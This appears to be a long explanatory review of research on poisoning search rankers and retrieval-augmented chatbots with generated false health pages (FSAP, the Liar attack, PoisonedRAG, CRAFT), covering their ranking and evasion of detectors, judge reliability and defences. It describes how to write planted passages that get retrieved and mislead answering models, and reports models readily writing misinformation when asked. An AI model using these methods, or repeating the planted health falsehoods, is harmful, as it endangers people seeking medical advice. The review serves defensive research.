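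Generation suits an attacker who cares only about the message, such as someone who wants people to believe that ice is good for burns and doesn't mind which page persuades them. With FSAP-InterQ, the attacker doesn't even need an existing false page about burns. The attacker still has to publish the new page where the search system will find it, but can write another for the next question without training a substitute model or testing edits.

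Limiting how often people can query a ranker would therefore make it harder to train a substitute, run AttChain or collect CRAFT's training data, but it would not affect FSAP's ability to write pages.

An attacker could also generate a false page and then edit it to rank higher. In the CRAFT study, Bigdeli and colleagues suggest using their method to promote documents generated by other attacks, but they don't test this. The gain might be small with FSAP, since its pages already outrank most of the helpful ones. It could be larger where a generated page competes with thousands of others that also match the query closely.

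## How does it compare with handcrafted templates?

An attacker can also produce new false pages with a template, which can mean two different things in research. One is a fixed text pattern inside the document, such as a copy of the search query as its opening line. The other is a fixed instruction in the prompt that tells a language model what false position to argue, and this instruction isn't visible to readers or search systems.

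### Copying the query into the document

Copying the query to the start of a passage worked so well in the EMPRA study because no text matches a query better than the query itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* calls this family of attacks Query+.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, used query copying against retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question after receiving documents from a search system. To succeed, a planted text has to reach the model and then lead it to the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG has a separate part for each job:

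planted text = copy of the question + short false passage

PoisonedRAG uses both a text pattern and an instruction. GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words from a fixed instruction containing the question and the answer the attacker wanted. The researchers then checked whether a model that saw only this passage would give that answer. If it didn't, they had GPT-4 write another. This took between one and three attempts on average.

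For each of 100 questions per collection, the researchers planted five texts among 2.7 to 8.8 million others. The system retrieved five texts per question and passed them to PaLM 2, a Google model. The table shows how often PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer and, in brackets, the share of planted texts that were retrieved.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
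| Copied question only | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| False passage only | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Both | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

The copied question always reached the model but almost never misled it. It was useful only for getting the passage retrieved, and on HotpotQA it was unnecessary for that.

The middle row is also relevant to FSAP, which Bigdeli and colleagues tested only in small pools. The passages in that row were written by a model and contained no copied text, and between about a third and nearly all of them reached the top five in a collection of millions. They were much shorter than FSAP's articles and answered narrow factual questions, so FSAP's rates could be quite different.

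### How well does PoisonedRAG work now?

The 97% success rate is now mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model because PaLM 2 was no longer available. The attack succeeded for 62% of questions on Natural Questions and 81% on each of the other two collections. The researchers think the change of model probably explains the lower rates.

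When they then added more texts with the correct answer to the Natural Questions collection, success fell to 11% with a medium-sized addition and 3% with a large one. For most of the questions, a search of the original collection finds only one correct text among the top five, so five planted texts can easily crowd it out. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.

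That seems too strong, because a single planted text often succeeds. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested PoisonedRAG with one text per question on eight models, including these three from OpenAI:

| Answering model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 66% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 46% | 30% |

Both newer models gave the attacker's answer more often than GPT-4o did. However, Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, counted mentions and endorsements separately. With one planted text per question on HotpotQA, 60 of 100 responses from a Llama 3 model contained the false answer. A second language model classified only 35 responses as endorsing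 it and nine as unclear.

Zou and colleagues checked their counts by reading the responses and found similar rates. With PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, for example, the count was 97%, and they found 98% by reading. But they planted five texts per question, which left the model little correct evidence against the false answer.

### Why are repeated patterns easier to filter?

A filter can look for a pattern without judging whether a document is true. Few honest pages contain a user's whole question word for word, so a copied question is a strong warning sign. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined one public set of test documents. The target question appeared in all 500 planted texts and in none of the 9,500 clean ones, so an ordinary text search would separate the two groups perfectly.

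Texts that argue for the same answer to the same question also resemble one another, even when their wording differs. When Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates, PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed at 97%, because GPT-4 had written each passage separately. Comparing meanings works much better. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the embeddings of retrieved texts in 900 cases, covering three attacks and three collections. In 896 of them, the planted texts were closer to each other than to the harmless ones.

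GuardRAG groups the retrieved texts by similarity and removes the most suspicious group, which must contain at least three texts. It removed 95% to 100% of the PoisonedRAG texts that the system had retrieved. With GPT-5 as the answering model, the attack then succeeded for 0% to 6% of questions. The filter also removed 3% to 10% of the harmless texts. Because the filter looks for groups, these results don't show how well it would deal with a single false page.

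Test documents that share an obvious pattern can also make a filter look better than it is. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used planted texts containing the target question. They then tested one published filter on PoisonedRAG texts and found that its AUC was 0.953 with the copied question and 0.758 without it (random guessing scores 0.5).

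FSAP has no step that copies the query, although a model might still use the question as a title. A filter's high score against PoisonedRAG is therefore weak evidence that it would catch FSAP's documents.

### Telling a model what to argue

In 2023, three teams studied what language models write when simply asked for misinformation. Pan and colleagues, in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, prompted GPT-3.5 without examples. They added one generated document per question to a large collection, then measured how often a question-answering system still gave the right answer.

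They tried four instructions. One was just to write a background article on the question, so any errors were the model's own. Another was to write an article supporting a supplied false answer, which is close to how PoisonedRAG's passages are written. The other two were to edit a factual article to fit the false answer, and to restate that answer in ten ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from one of the systems, using either a bi-encoder or BM25 to find documents.

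| Planted document | General questions, bi-encoder | COVID-19 news, bi-encoder | General questions, BM25 | COVID-19 news, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 23.6 | 41.2 | 29.0 |
| Background article | 47.4 | 20.1 | 39.3 | 18.9 |
| Article for a false answer | 42.3 | 15.7 | 32.9 | 13.5 |
| Edited factual article | 42.8 | 19.3 | 32.4 | 23.1 |
| False answer restated ten times | 30.5 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 9.1 |

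A new article did about as much damage as an edited one on general questions, and clearly more on COVID-19 news. The ten restatements did the most damage in every column, so a text can mislead a question-answering system even if a human reader would find it odd.

Across all the systems in the study, the three deliberate methods reduced accuracy by 14% to 54% with the bi-encoder and by 20% to 87% with BM25. These figures count every wrong answer, so they don't show how often a system gave the answer the attacker wanted.

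In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues had ten models write 1,200 news articles supporting 20 false narratives, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Half the prompts gave only the narrative's title, and half added a paragraph of background. Two people then rated each of the 840 articles from seven of the models.

Falcon, an open model, was the only one that tended to argue against the narratives or refuse. ChatGPT sometimes did so, while Vicuna and the largest GPT-3 model readily wrote convincing articles with new arguments. Among three sizes of GPT-3, the larger models wrote better and supported the falsehoods more.

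The background paragraph made articles agree more with the narrative but contain fewer new arguments, because the models reused the ones in the prompt. So an attacker can steer an article's content by adding a description, without showing the model any finished articles.

Vykopal and colleagues also found the articles "quite detectable". But Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, concluded that misinformation from language models can be harder to detect than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. They had ChatGPT and several sizes of Llama 2 and Vicuna paraphrase texts, rewrite them or write new ones, and tested both people and automatic detectors on the results.

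The two results are compatible because Vykopal and colleagues tested whether software could tell that a machine had written an article, while Chen and Shu tested whether people and software could tell that a text was misinformation. A detector could be good at recognizing machine-written articles and still be unable to distinguish a false health article from an accurate one by the same model.

None of these studies measured how high the documents would rank against accurate pages. Bigdeli and colleagues did, using a newer model. Some newer models refuse to write hate speech, but GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, wrote arguments for nearly every false health position they assigned it. DeepSeek did this much less often on COVID-19. Models released since then may refuse more often or less often.

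### The Liar attack

The Liar attack is the FSAP experiment's version of this method. Its prompt contains a topic's keywords, the full question and whether to argue that the treatment helps or that it doesn't. For ice on burns, an attacker would fill in the question and choose "helpful". Unlike FSAP's prompt, the Liar prompt has no examples, but the test was otherwise the same.

Bigdeli and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable in rank, with the Liar attack slightly ahead in some cases. The Liar attack's best reported MHDR is 99.2%, for the 2020 topics with text-embedding-3-small, where FSAP-InterQ scored 96.4%.

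The gap looks small because both figures are close to the maximum. The Liar documents failed to outrank a helpful page in 0.8% of individual comparisons, while the FSAP-InterQ documents failed in 3.6%, more than four times as often. The formula linking MHDR to the formal goal implies that at least 92% of the Liar documents outranked every helpful page, compared with at least 64% of the FSAP-InterQ documents.

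This is one result for 22 topics, however, and Bigdeli and colleagues don't report whether the difference is statistically significant. The Liar attack may also have had a small advantage. Its prompt included both the keywords and the full question, and the rankers scored each page against both, but the formula for FSAP includes only a query. If the actual FSAP prompts also left out the full question, it would have been easier for the Liar attack to generate documents that matched the text used for scoring.

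### Do examples make the text more realistic?

Bigdeli and colleagues attribute the Liar attack's success to the stated position. They argue that FSAP is still the more realistic threat, because its documents copy the structure and style of harmful pages that people wrote. They also argue that these documents are harder to detect.

The paper doesn't measure realism directly. It lists an analysis of stylistic diversity among its contributions but reports no results for it, and no human readers compared the documents. A suitable test would be to mix FSAP documents, Liar documents and harmful web pages, and ask readers which ones a person had written.

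GPT-4o served as the detector, judging whether each document looked adversarial. On the 2021 topics, 94.3% of FSAP-InterQ's documents passed, compared with 83.4% of the Liar attack's. FSAP-IntraQ also uses human-written examples, but only 85.6% of its documents passed, so imitating human style can't fully explain the difference. FSAP-InterQ's documents also supported the false position less often, which may have made GPT-4o less likely to flag them.

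### What examples add to an instruction

Using examples did not improve rank in the experiments. The Liar attack ranked as high or slightly higher with a much shorter prompt, and it doesn't require the attacker to find any harmful pages.

Examples may still improve a document's style, especially if the model is weak. Zou and colleagues added two examples to their instruction when they replaced GPT-4 with less capable models. With passages from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 92% of questions on Natural Questions, 96% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS MARCO. But the paper doesn't report results for the same models without examples, so we don't know how much the examples helped.

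The FSAP experiment leaves the same question open, because none of its prompts both stated the position and included examples. For defenders, the Liar results mean that preventing attackers from getting collections of harmful pages would not prevent this kind of attack.

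## How are the documents tested for harm and detectability?

To mislead people, a false page has to do more than rank high. It also has to argue the false position, and it must get past any filter between the search system and the reader. Bigdeli and colleagues measured both with GPT-4o, which received each document with a fixed instruction and no examples:

- Stance alignment is the share of generated documents that argue the false position the attacker intended. A page about ice and burns counts if it recommends ice.
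- Detection pass rate is the share of generated documents that the detector does not flag as adversarial.

The study tests for harm only by stance alignment, which doesn't measure how dangerous the advice is. A page that mildly suggests ice for a small burn counts the same as one that tells a cancer patient to give up treatment. Stance alignment also doesn't show whether a reader would believe the page.

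| Method | Writer | Topics | Stance alignment | Detection pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSAP-InterQ | GPT-4o | 2020 | 67.9% | 82.9% |
| FSAP-InterQ | GPT-4o | 2021 | 85.2% | 94.3% |
| FSAP-IntraQ | GPT-4o | 2021 | 98.7% | 85.6% |
| Liar | GPT-4o | 2020 | Near 100% | Below 50% |
| Liar | GPT-4o | 2021 | Near 100% | 83.4% |
| FSAP-InterQ | DeepSeek | 2020 | 31.1% | 97.9% |
| FSAP-InterQ | DeepSeek | 2021 | 75.1% | 96.5% |
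| Liar | DeepSeek | 2020 | 35.2% | 87.6% |
| Liar | DeepSeek | 2021 | 74.7% | 92.6% |

The researchers plotted FSAP-IntraQ's 2020 results without giving the values, and they did not repeat that variant with DeepSeek.

Some of the differences between methods are very small. Each 2021 rate covers 229 documents, so FSAP-IntraQ's lead over the Liar attack in the detection test is five documents. With DeepSeek, the two methods differ in stance alignment by one document on the 2021 topics, and the paper mistakenly describes the lower figure as the higher one.

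### Why the two rates have to be read together

A page that correctly advises against putting ice on burns contains nothing false for a detector to flag. An attack's detection pass rate can therefore rise when the attack fails to produce false documents.

The 2020 results fit this pattern: across the four methods, the less often the documents argued the false position, the more often they passed. DeepSeek's FSAP-InterQ documents passed most often and GPT-4o's Liar documents least often. Bigdeli and colleagues present DeepSeek's 97.9% pass rate as a sign that its documents are harder to detect, but more than two-thirds of those documents did not argue the false position.

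The useful number is the share of documents that do both, which the paper doesn't give. The two published rates still set limits on it. Call the stance alignment a and the detection pass rate b. The detector flagged 100% − b of the documents. Even if every flagged document argued the false position, a − (100% − b) of the documents would have argued it and passed. The share also can't be larger than either rate alone, so

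a + b − 100% ≤ share that does both ≤ the smaller of a and b

| Method and writer | 2020 topics | 2021 topics |
|---|---|---|
| FSAP-InterQ, GPT-4o | 50.8% to 67.9% | 79.5% to 85.2% |
| FSAP-IntraQ, GPT-4o | No values given | 84.3% to 85.6% |
| Liar, GPT-4o | Below 50% | At most 83.4% |
| FSAP-InterQ, DeepSeek | 29.0% to 31.1% | 71.6% to 75.1% |
| Liar, DeepSeek | 22.8% to 35.2% | 67.3% to 74.7% |

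On the 2021 topics, FSAP-InterQ's lead over the Liar attack nearly disappears on the combined measure. With GPT-4o as the writer, it was 10.9 percentage points ahead in the detection test, but on the combined measure it could be about two points ahead or four behind. It keeps its advantage on the 2020 topics because fewer than half of the Liar documents passed. The ranges for DeepSeek overlap in both years, so they don't show which method did better.

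The combined share is a suitable measure for an attacker who publishes everything the model writes. An attacker who reads the documents first can discard those that give the right advice, and would care more about how often the detector flags the rest. For FSAP-InterQ with GPT-4o on the 2021 topics, the detector flags at most 5.7 of every 85.2 such documents, or 6.7%, compared with about 17% for the Liar attack. On the 2020 topics, it flags at most 25% for FSAP-InterQ and roughly half or more for the Liar attack. GPT-4o therefore flagged a smaller share of FSAP-InterQ's false documents than of the Liar attack's, even though FSAP-InterQ produced fewer of them.

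The same reasoning can be applied to rank. When MonoT5 ranked pages for the 2021 topics, at least 72% of GPT-4o's FSAP-InterQ documents outranked every helpful page, so at least 51.5% must have done so while also arguing the false position and passing the detector. For the 2020 topics, the guaranteed minimum is only 14.8%, even with the ranker that favoured these documents most.

### What does a pass mean?

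The word "adversarial" leaves the detector's task unclear. GPT-4o might flag a page because its advice is wrong, because it looks worded to manipulate a search system, or because it seems machine-written.

When GPT-4o passed most of the documents it had written in the FSAP study, it was probably judging something other than authorship. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave GPT-4o 60 articles and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o had written the other half to match their headlines. It recognised all 30 of its own articles and mistook three of the human ones for AI writing.

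The wording of the instruction can also change the result. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o reason before it answered, it recognised only 19 of its 30 articles, and its false alarms fell from three to one. Bigdeli and colleagues report results for a single instruction, so it is unclear how much their pass rates depend on its wording.

A pass rate is also hard to interpret without the detector's false-positive rate, the share of honest documents that it flags. A detector that never flags anything gives every attack a pass rate of 100%. GPT-4o flagged 5.7% of its FSAP-InterQ documents for 2021. If it also flags 5.7% of honest health pages, it can't tell the two apart. If it flags only 0.5% of honest pages, it is about 11 times as likely to flag a false one, so it can partly distinguish them even though it misses most false pages.

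Bigdeli and colleagues do not report this false-positive rate, although they could have measured it on their 422 helpful pages. Other research suggests it may be low. *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (2025) found false-positive rates of 1.8% when language models checked chatbot answers for health misinformation and 0.8% when they checked Reddit posts. But those tests used different instructions and texts much shorter than web pages.

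A detector's false-positive rate depends on its threshold for flagging a text. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, labels each text "AI", "mixed" or "human" and gives its confidence in the label. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate was very low when only "AI" labels counted as flags, and about ten times higher when "mixed" and less confident labels also counted. A stricter threshold would lower an attack's pass rate but flag more honest writers, so pass rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate.

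### Can a model judge its own writing?

In the main FSAP experiment, GPT-4o both wrote and assessed the documents, so its assessments may be affected by self-preference, a tendency of models to rate their own output too highly.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested for it in medicine. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank that a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven gave the same answer:

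bias = average rank from the other models − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places.

The cause may be style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so the sets contained no prose of the models' own. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had picked each set. They gave higher scores to sets labeled with their own name, whether or not the label was true. The FSAP documents are whole articles, so GPT-4o could have responded to its own style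 even without a label.

There is no clear sign that GPT-4o favoured its own documents when judging. It flagged them more often than DeepSeek's for both methods and both years, the opposite of what self-preference predicts. But DeepSeek's documents argued the false position less often, which could hide such a bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends comparing a judge's scores with a trusted outside judgement, because a raw difference between two writers mixes bias with real differences in their texts. For FSAP, that would mean having people assess at least a sample of the documents, but Bigdeli and colleagues report no such assessments.

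### How reliable are model judges on health claims?

Even an unbiased judge can get a document's stance wrong, because stance is one of the harder things to assess. In *An Audit and Analysis*, language models were good at identifying texts that contained misinformation, but their agreement with the reference labels fell to 85% when they also had to decide whether a text endorsed the false claim. Phrases such as "warrants further investigation" often caused errors. Such phrases are common in health articles, and assessing stance alignment also requires deciding whether a text endorses a claim.

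*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six model judges on about 350 chatbot answers and their translations. The judges were more consistent about violence and other obvious harms than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. A false health page is more like the second group because it is polite and reads like ordinary advice.

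Their results also show why simple agreement can mislead. One judge gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time on the advice questions, but it called almost every answer safe, so it would have agreed with itself almost as often by chance. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

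When detectors pass more than 90% of documents, their agreement needs to be corrected for chance. Two detectors that each pass 95% of documents at random would still agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). If they agree on 93%, kappa is only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, which reuses the FSAP documents, took more care with its judge. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which comes from a different family than the models that wrote the chatbot answers, to classify the position each answer took. GPT-4o mini then classified the same answers. Agreement between the two models was very good, with a kappa of 0.90 for the 2020 topics and 0.82 for 2021. But people did not check the labels, and two models can make the same mistake. The models also labeled chatbot answers rather than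 the FSAP documents, so their agreement doesn't validate the stance alignment figures.

Judges that are accurate on ordinary text can do much worse on text from attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judges with 6,642 human labels of outputs from attempts to make chatbots give harmful answers. The judges' accuracy often fell to near chance, and their errors made the attacks look more successful than they were. This was a hard test, because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful.

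### Correcting a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For stance alignment, sensitivity is the chance that the judge recognises a document that argues the false position, and specificity is the chance that it correctly rejects one that doesn't. If GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% (invented values), its raw rate of 85.2% for FSAP-InterQ on the 2021 topics would rise only slightly, to 86.9%. DeepSeek's 31.1% for 2020 would fall to 14.8%, because the judge would have wrongly counted many documents as arguing the false position. False positives distort a low rate more because there are more negative documents to misjudge.

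Lee and colleagues estimate the two values with a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled items narrow the uncertainty in the corrected rate to less than ten percentage points. Each FSAP variant produced only 422 documents, so people could have labelled them all.

The TREC pools would also have provided a rough calibration set with little extra work. Assessors had already recorded the position of 422 helpful and 296 harmful pages, and GPT-4o could have judged the same pages. However, people wrote those pages, and a judge may make different errors on generated text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that researchers need to justify using one calibration set for several models. This matters when comparing GPT-4o with DeepSeek, because the judge could be more accurate on one model's documents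 than on the other's.

### Do dedicated detectors do better?

GPT-4o is now a poor stand-in for the detectors a false page would face. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 language models whether a person or an AI had written a text. On a varied sample of 860 documents, including some that a model had only polished, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2 was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%.

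On a larger set, another recent model, Gemini 4 Carbon, recognised 97% of the texts that were entirely machine-written and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. This matches Pangram, a commercial detector trained for the task. Desai and colleagues tested frontier models on news articles published after the models' release and found that the models flagged 0.5% to 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human. Pangram may have misclassified some of these.

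Detectors that learn from examples can fail when new models appear. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They trained detectors on rewrites by each developer's earlier versions and set them to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for the first version of GPT-5 and 3.8% for a new open-weight model.

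When Nakajima and Mizuno added a detector for every version and ran all 23 side by side, the detectors caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. An earlier version of Pangram than the one Desai and colleagues tested flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed most of the rewrites by one new model.

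Small tests can miss detector errors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and on newly generated ones, and neither made a mistake. But 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as about 1.5%.

These detectors would probably recognise many FSAP documents as machine-written, but they would also flag accurate pages that honest writers produced with a model's help.

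### Can people tell?

In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants were also better at judging whether a news text was fake (68.1% correct) than whether an AI wrote it (58.4%). Those who took more than 34 seconds over a text were better at spotting fakes than those who answered faster (74.1% against 67.3%). Accuracy fell from 71.2% to 60.9% as people judged more texts.

*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between the scores they gave human-written and machine-written news. People who said they knew a lot about fake news were somewhat more accurate. In *Interrupting the Chain*, such people were more suspicious but hardly more accurate, so it is unclear whether this knowledge helps.

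Readers who know the subject may also miss fakes. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans were good at recognising true news about their country but worse than other participants at spotting fake stories written by GPT-4o. They relied more on what they knew and on specific details, while participants from elsewhere focused more on the writing and logic. A fluent health page with invented details might similarly mislead informed readers, though the study didn't test this.

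Experience with language models seems to matter more for recognising their style. Four of the people Russell and colleagues hired rarely used a model for writing. They recognised 57% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing. Five others, who often used models for writing, recognised 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. Across the whole study, the majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Nine people are too few to represent the public, but the gap between the groups is very large.

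In all these studies, participants knew that some of the texts might be fake or machine-written. Someone who has just burned a hand and searches for help is probably less suspicious, so the results may overstate how well searchers would spot such texts. None of the studies used FSAP's documents.

### Measures of fluency for edited documents

To assess detectability, researchers who study editing attacks instead check whether the changes have damaged the text. Bigdeli and colleagues used four kinds of measure in the CRAFT study.

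For a text of N words or pieces of words, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words))

A perplexity of 45 means the next word was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from 45 equally likely words. A clumsy insertion makes the next words harder to predict, which raises the perplexity. The study used GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than GPT-4o.

The acceptability score comes from a classifier trained on sentences that linguists had labeled well formed or badly formed. To measure grammar, the researchers counted the corrections that LanguageTool, a writing checker, proposed for a sample of 100 documents. They also ran a spam detector based on the terms in a document.

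| Version of the passage | Grammar corrections | Perplexity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 8.5 | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 5.6 | 135.3 | 0.2 |
| PAT | 3.4 | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 2.4 | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 4.0 | 40.0 | 0.6 |
| AttChain | 2.1 | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT, 32-billion-parameter model | 2.2 | 44.8 | 0.7 |
| CRAFT, 70-billion-parameter model | 2.2 | 42.5 | 0.8 |

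PRADA and Brittle-BERT, which swap words or add triggers, clearly damage the text. The methods that add or rewrite sentences do much better, and the output of CRAFT's larger version is as good as the original text on all three measures. The spam test flagged its passages about as often as the originals, but flagged those from EMPRA and AttChain more often.

Any one of these measures alone could give the wrong impression of an attack, because they don't always give consistent results. EMPRA's passages have the lowest perplexity in the table, but they need almost twice as many grammar corrections as the originals and score lower on acceptability. The sentences it adds may be easy to predict but fit badly into the passage.

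The perplexity of ordinary human text also varies a great deal. In the data used to build CRAFT's training set, the original passages from ranks 51–100 had an average perplexity of 37.3, and those from the bottom of the list averaged 51.4. Editing raised the first group's average to 42.4, still below the second group's unedited average. A filter with one fixed limit on perplexity therefore couldn't separate edited passages from unedited ones.

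These measures are even less informative about newly generated pages, which have no joins between old and new text. An accurate page and a false one written by the same model would probably get the same scores. A filter that removed pages with high perplexity would mostly catch awkward human writing.

The CRAFT study also reports an "adversarial detection pass" rate, the same name that the FSAP study uses for its second rate, but the two are not comparable. The CRAFT rate is the share of passages that the acceptability classifier labeled well formed, while the FSAP rate is the share of documents that GPT-4o did not flag. A false page could pass the CRAFT test every time if it is well formed.

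### What would a sound evaluation report?

The simplest improvement would be to count the documents that outrank every helpful page, argue the false position and pass the detector. Bigdeli and colleagues had all three results for each document, so this count would need no new experiment and would replace the bounds with an exact figure.

People should also assess the documents. TREC-style assessors could read a mix of generated and human-written pages, without knowing which is which, and record each page's position, usefulness and credibility. Their labels would show how accurate GPT-4o's verdicts were for each writer. A finer scale could separate pages that firmly recommend a dangerous treatment from pages that only hint at it.

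To test detectability, researchers would run the same detector with the same instruction on three further sets of pages: helpful pages written by people, harmful pages written by people, and accurate pages written by the model that produced the false ones. The helpful pages would give the false-positive rate. The harmful pages would show whether generated misinformation is harder to flag than misinformation written by people. If the detector flagged the model's accurate pages as often as its false ones, it would be responding to how the pages are written rather than to the advice in them.

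A pass rate should be reported with the false-positive rate at which it was measured, for example 1%, and with results from several detectors, including some newer than the model that wrote the documents. It should also have a confidence interval that accounts for errors by the judge and the small number of topics.

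## What happens when a chatbot answers from these documents?

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, so a false page can mislead people who never open it. The usual design is RAG, the kind of system that PoisonedRAG attacks. It has three steps:

1. A search system ranks documents by how relevant they are to the user's question.
2. The system copies the top few documents, or passages from them, into a prompt along with the question.
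3. A language model writes an answer based on the whole prompt.

RAG gives a model information that its training data lacked and makes it less likely to invent facts. But the model receives the documents as plain text, and nothing in the prompt shows which of them are true.

FSAP's rankings suggest that its documents could pass the first step. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues studied the last step by giving the FSAP study's documents to six language models.

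### How the test worked

The researchers used the same 22 questions from 2020 and 27 from 2021, and asked each in three ways. The neutral version was the original question, the consistent version presupposed the right answer, and the inconsistent version presupposed the wrong one. For example, ice doesn't help burns, so the user in the consistent version has heard that it does but doesn't believe it. In the inconsistent version, the user's doctor recommends ice, and the user asks how it works. For a treatment that does help, the doubtful user's question is the inconsistent version and the question citing a doctor is the consistent one.

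There were four set-ups:

- With a single document, the model received the question and one helpful, harmful or generated document. The researchers also asked every question without a document.
- With a pair, it received one helpful document and one harmful or generated document, in either order.
- With a ranked pool, the researchers cut all the documents into overlapping passages of 512 words, and the model received the ten that MonoT5 ranked highest.
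- With a weighted pool, it received eight passages of one kind followed by two of the other.

All six models took the first test, and only GPT-4.1 took the rest. The results are ground-truth alignment rates:

ground-truth alignment rate = (answers that take the medically correct position) / (all answers)

Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the position of each answer, and GPT-4o mini's classifications agreed closely with Gemini's. An answer that takes no clear position presumably counts as a failure, as a wrong answer does.

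### One document at a time

The table shows the percentage of correct answers to neutral questions.

| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, 2021 | GPT-5, 2021 | GPT-4.1, 2020 | GPT-5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful, human-written | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful, rewritten | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Harmful, paraphrased | 62.9 | 57.7 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
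| Helpful, with facts inverted | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| FSAP-InterQ | 20.5 | 25.3 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| FSAP-IntraQ | 6.1 | 6.5 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
| Liar | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

GPT-4.1 answered most questions correctly without a document. On the 2021 topics, it got most questions wrong with five of the seven kinds of misleading document, compared with only two (FSAP-IntraQ and Liar) on the 2020 topics. GPT-5 was clearly more robust than GPT-4.1 on the 2020 topics, but hardly more so on the 2021 topics. The first row is less precise than the others because it seems to rest on one answer per question. If so, GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-5 in that row is 24 correct answers to 22.

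The other four models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and three downloadable ones, the smallest with eight billion parameters. Size and developer made little difference to accuracy. On neutral 2021 questions, the four models answered correctly 15.3% to 21.0% of the time when given an FSAP-InterQ document and 0.4% to 2.2% when given a Liar document.

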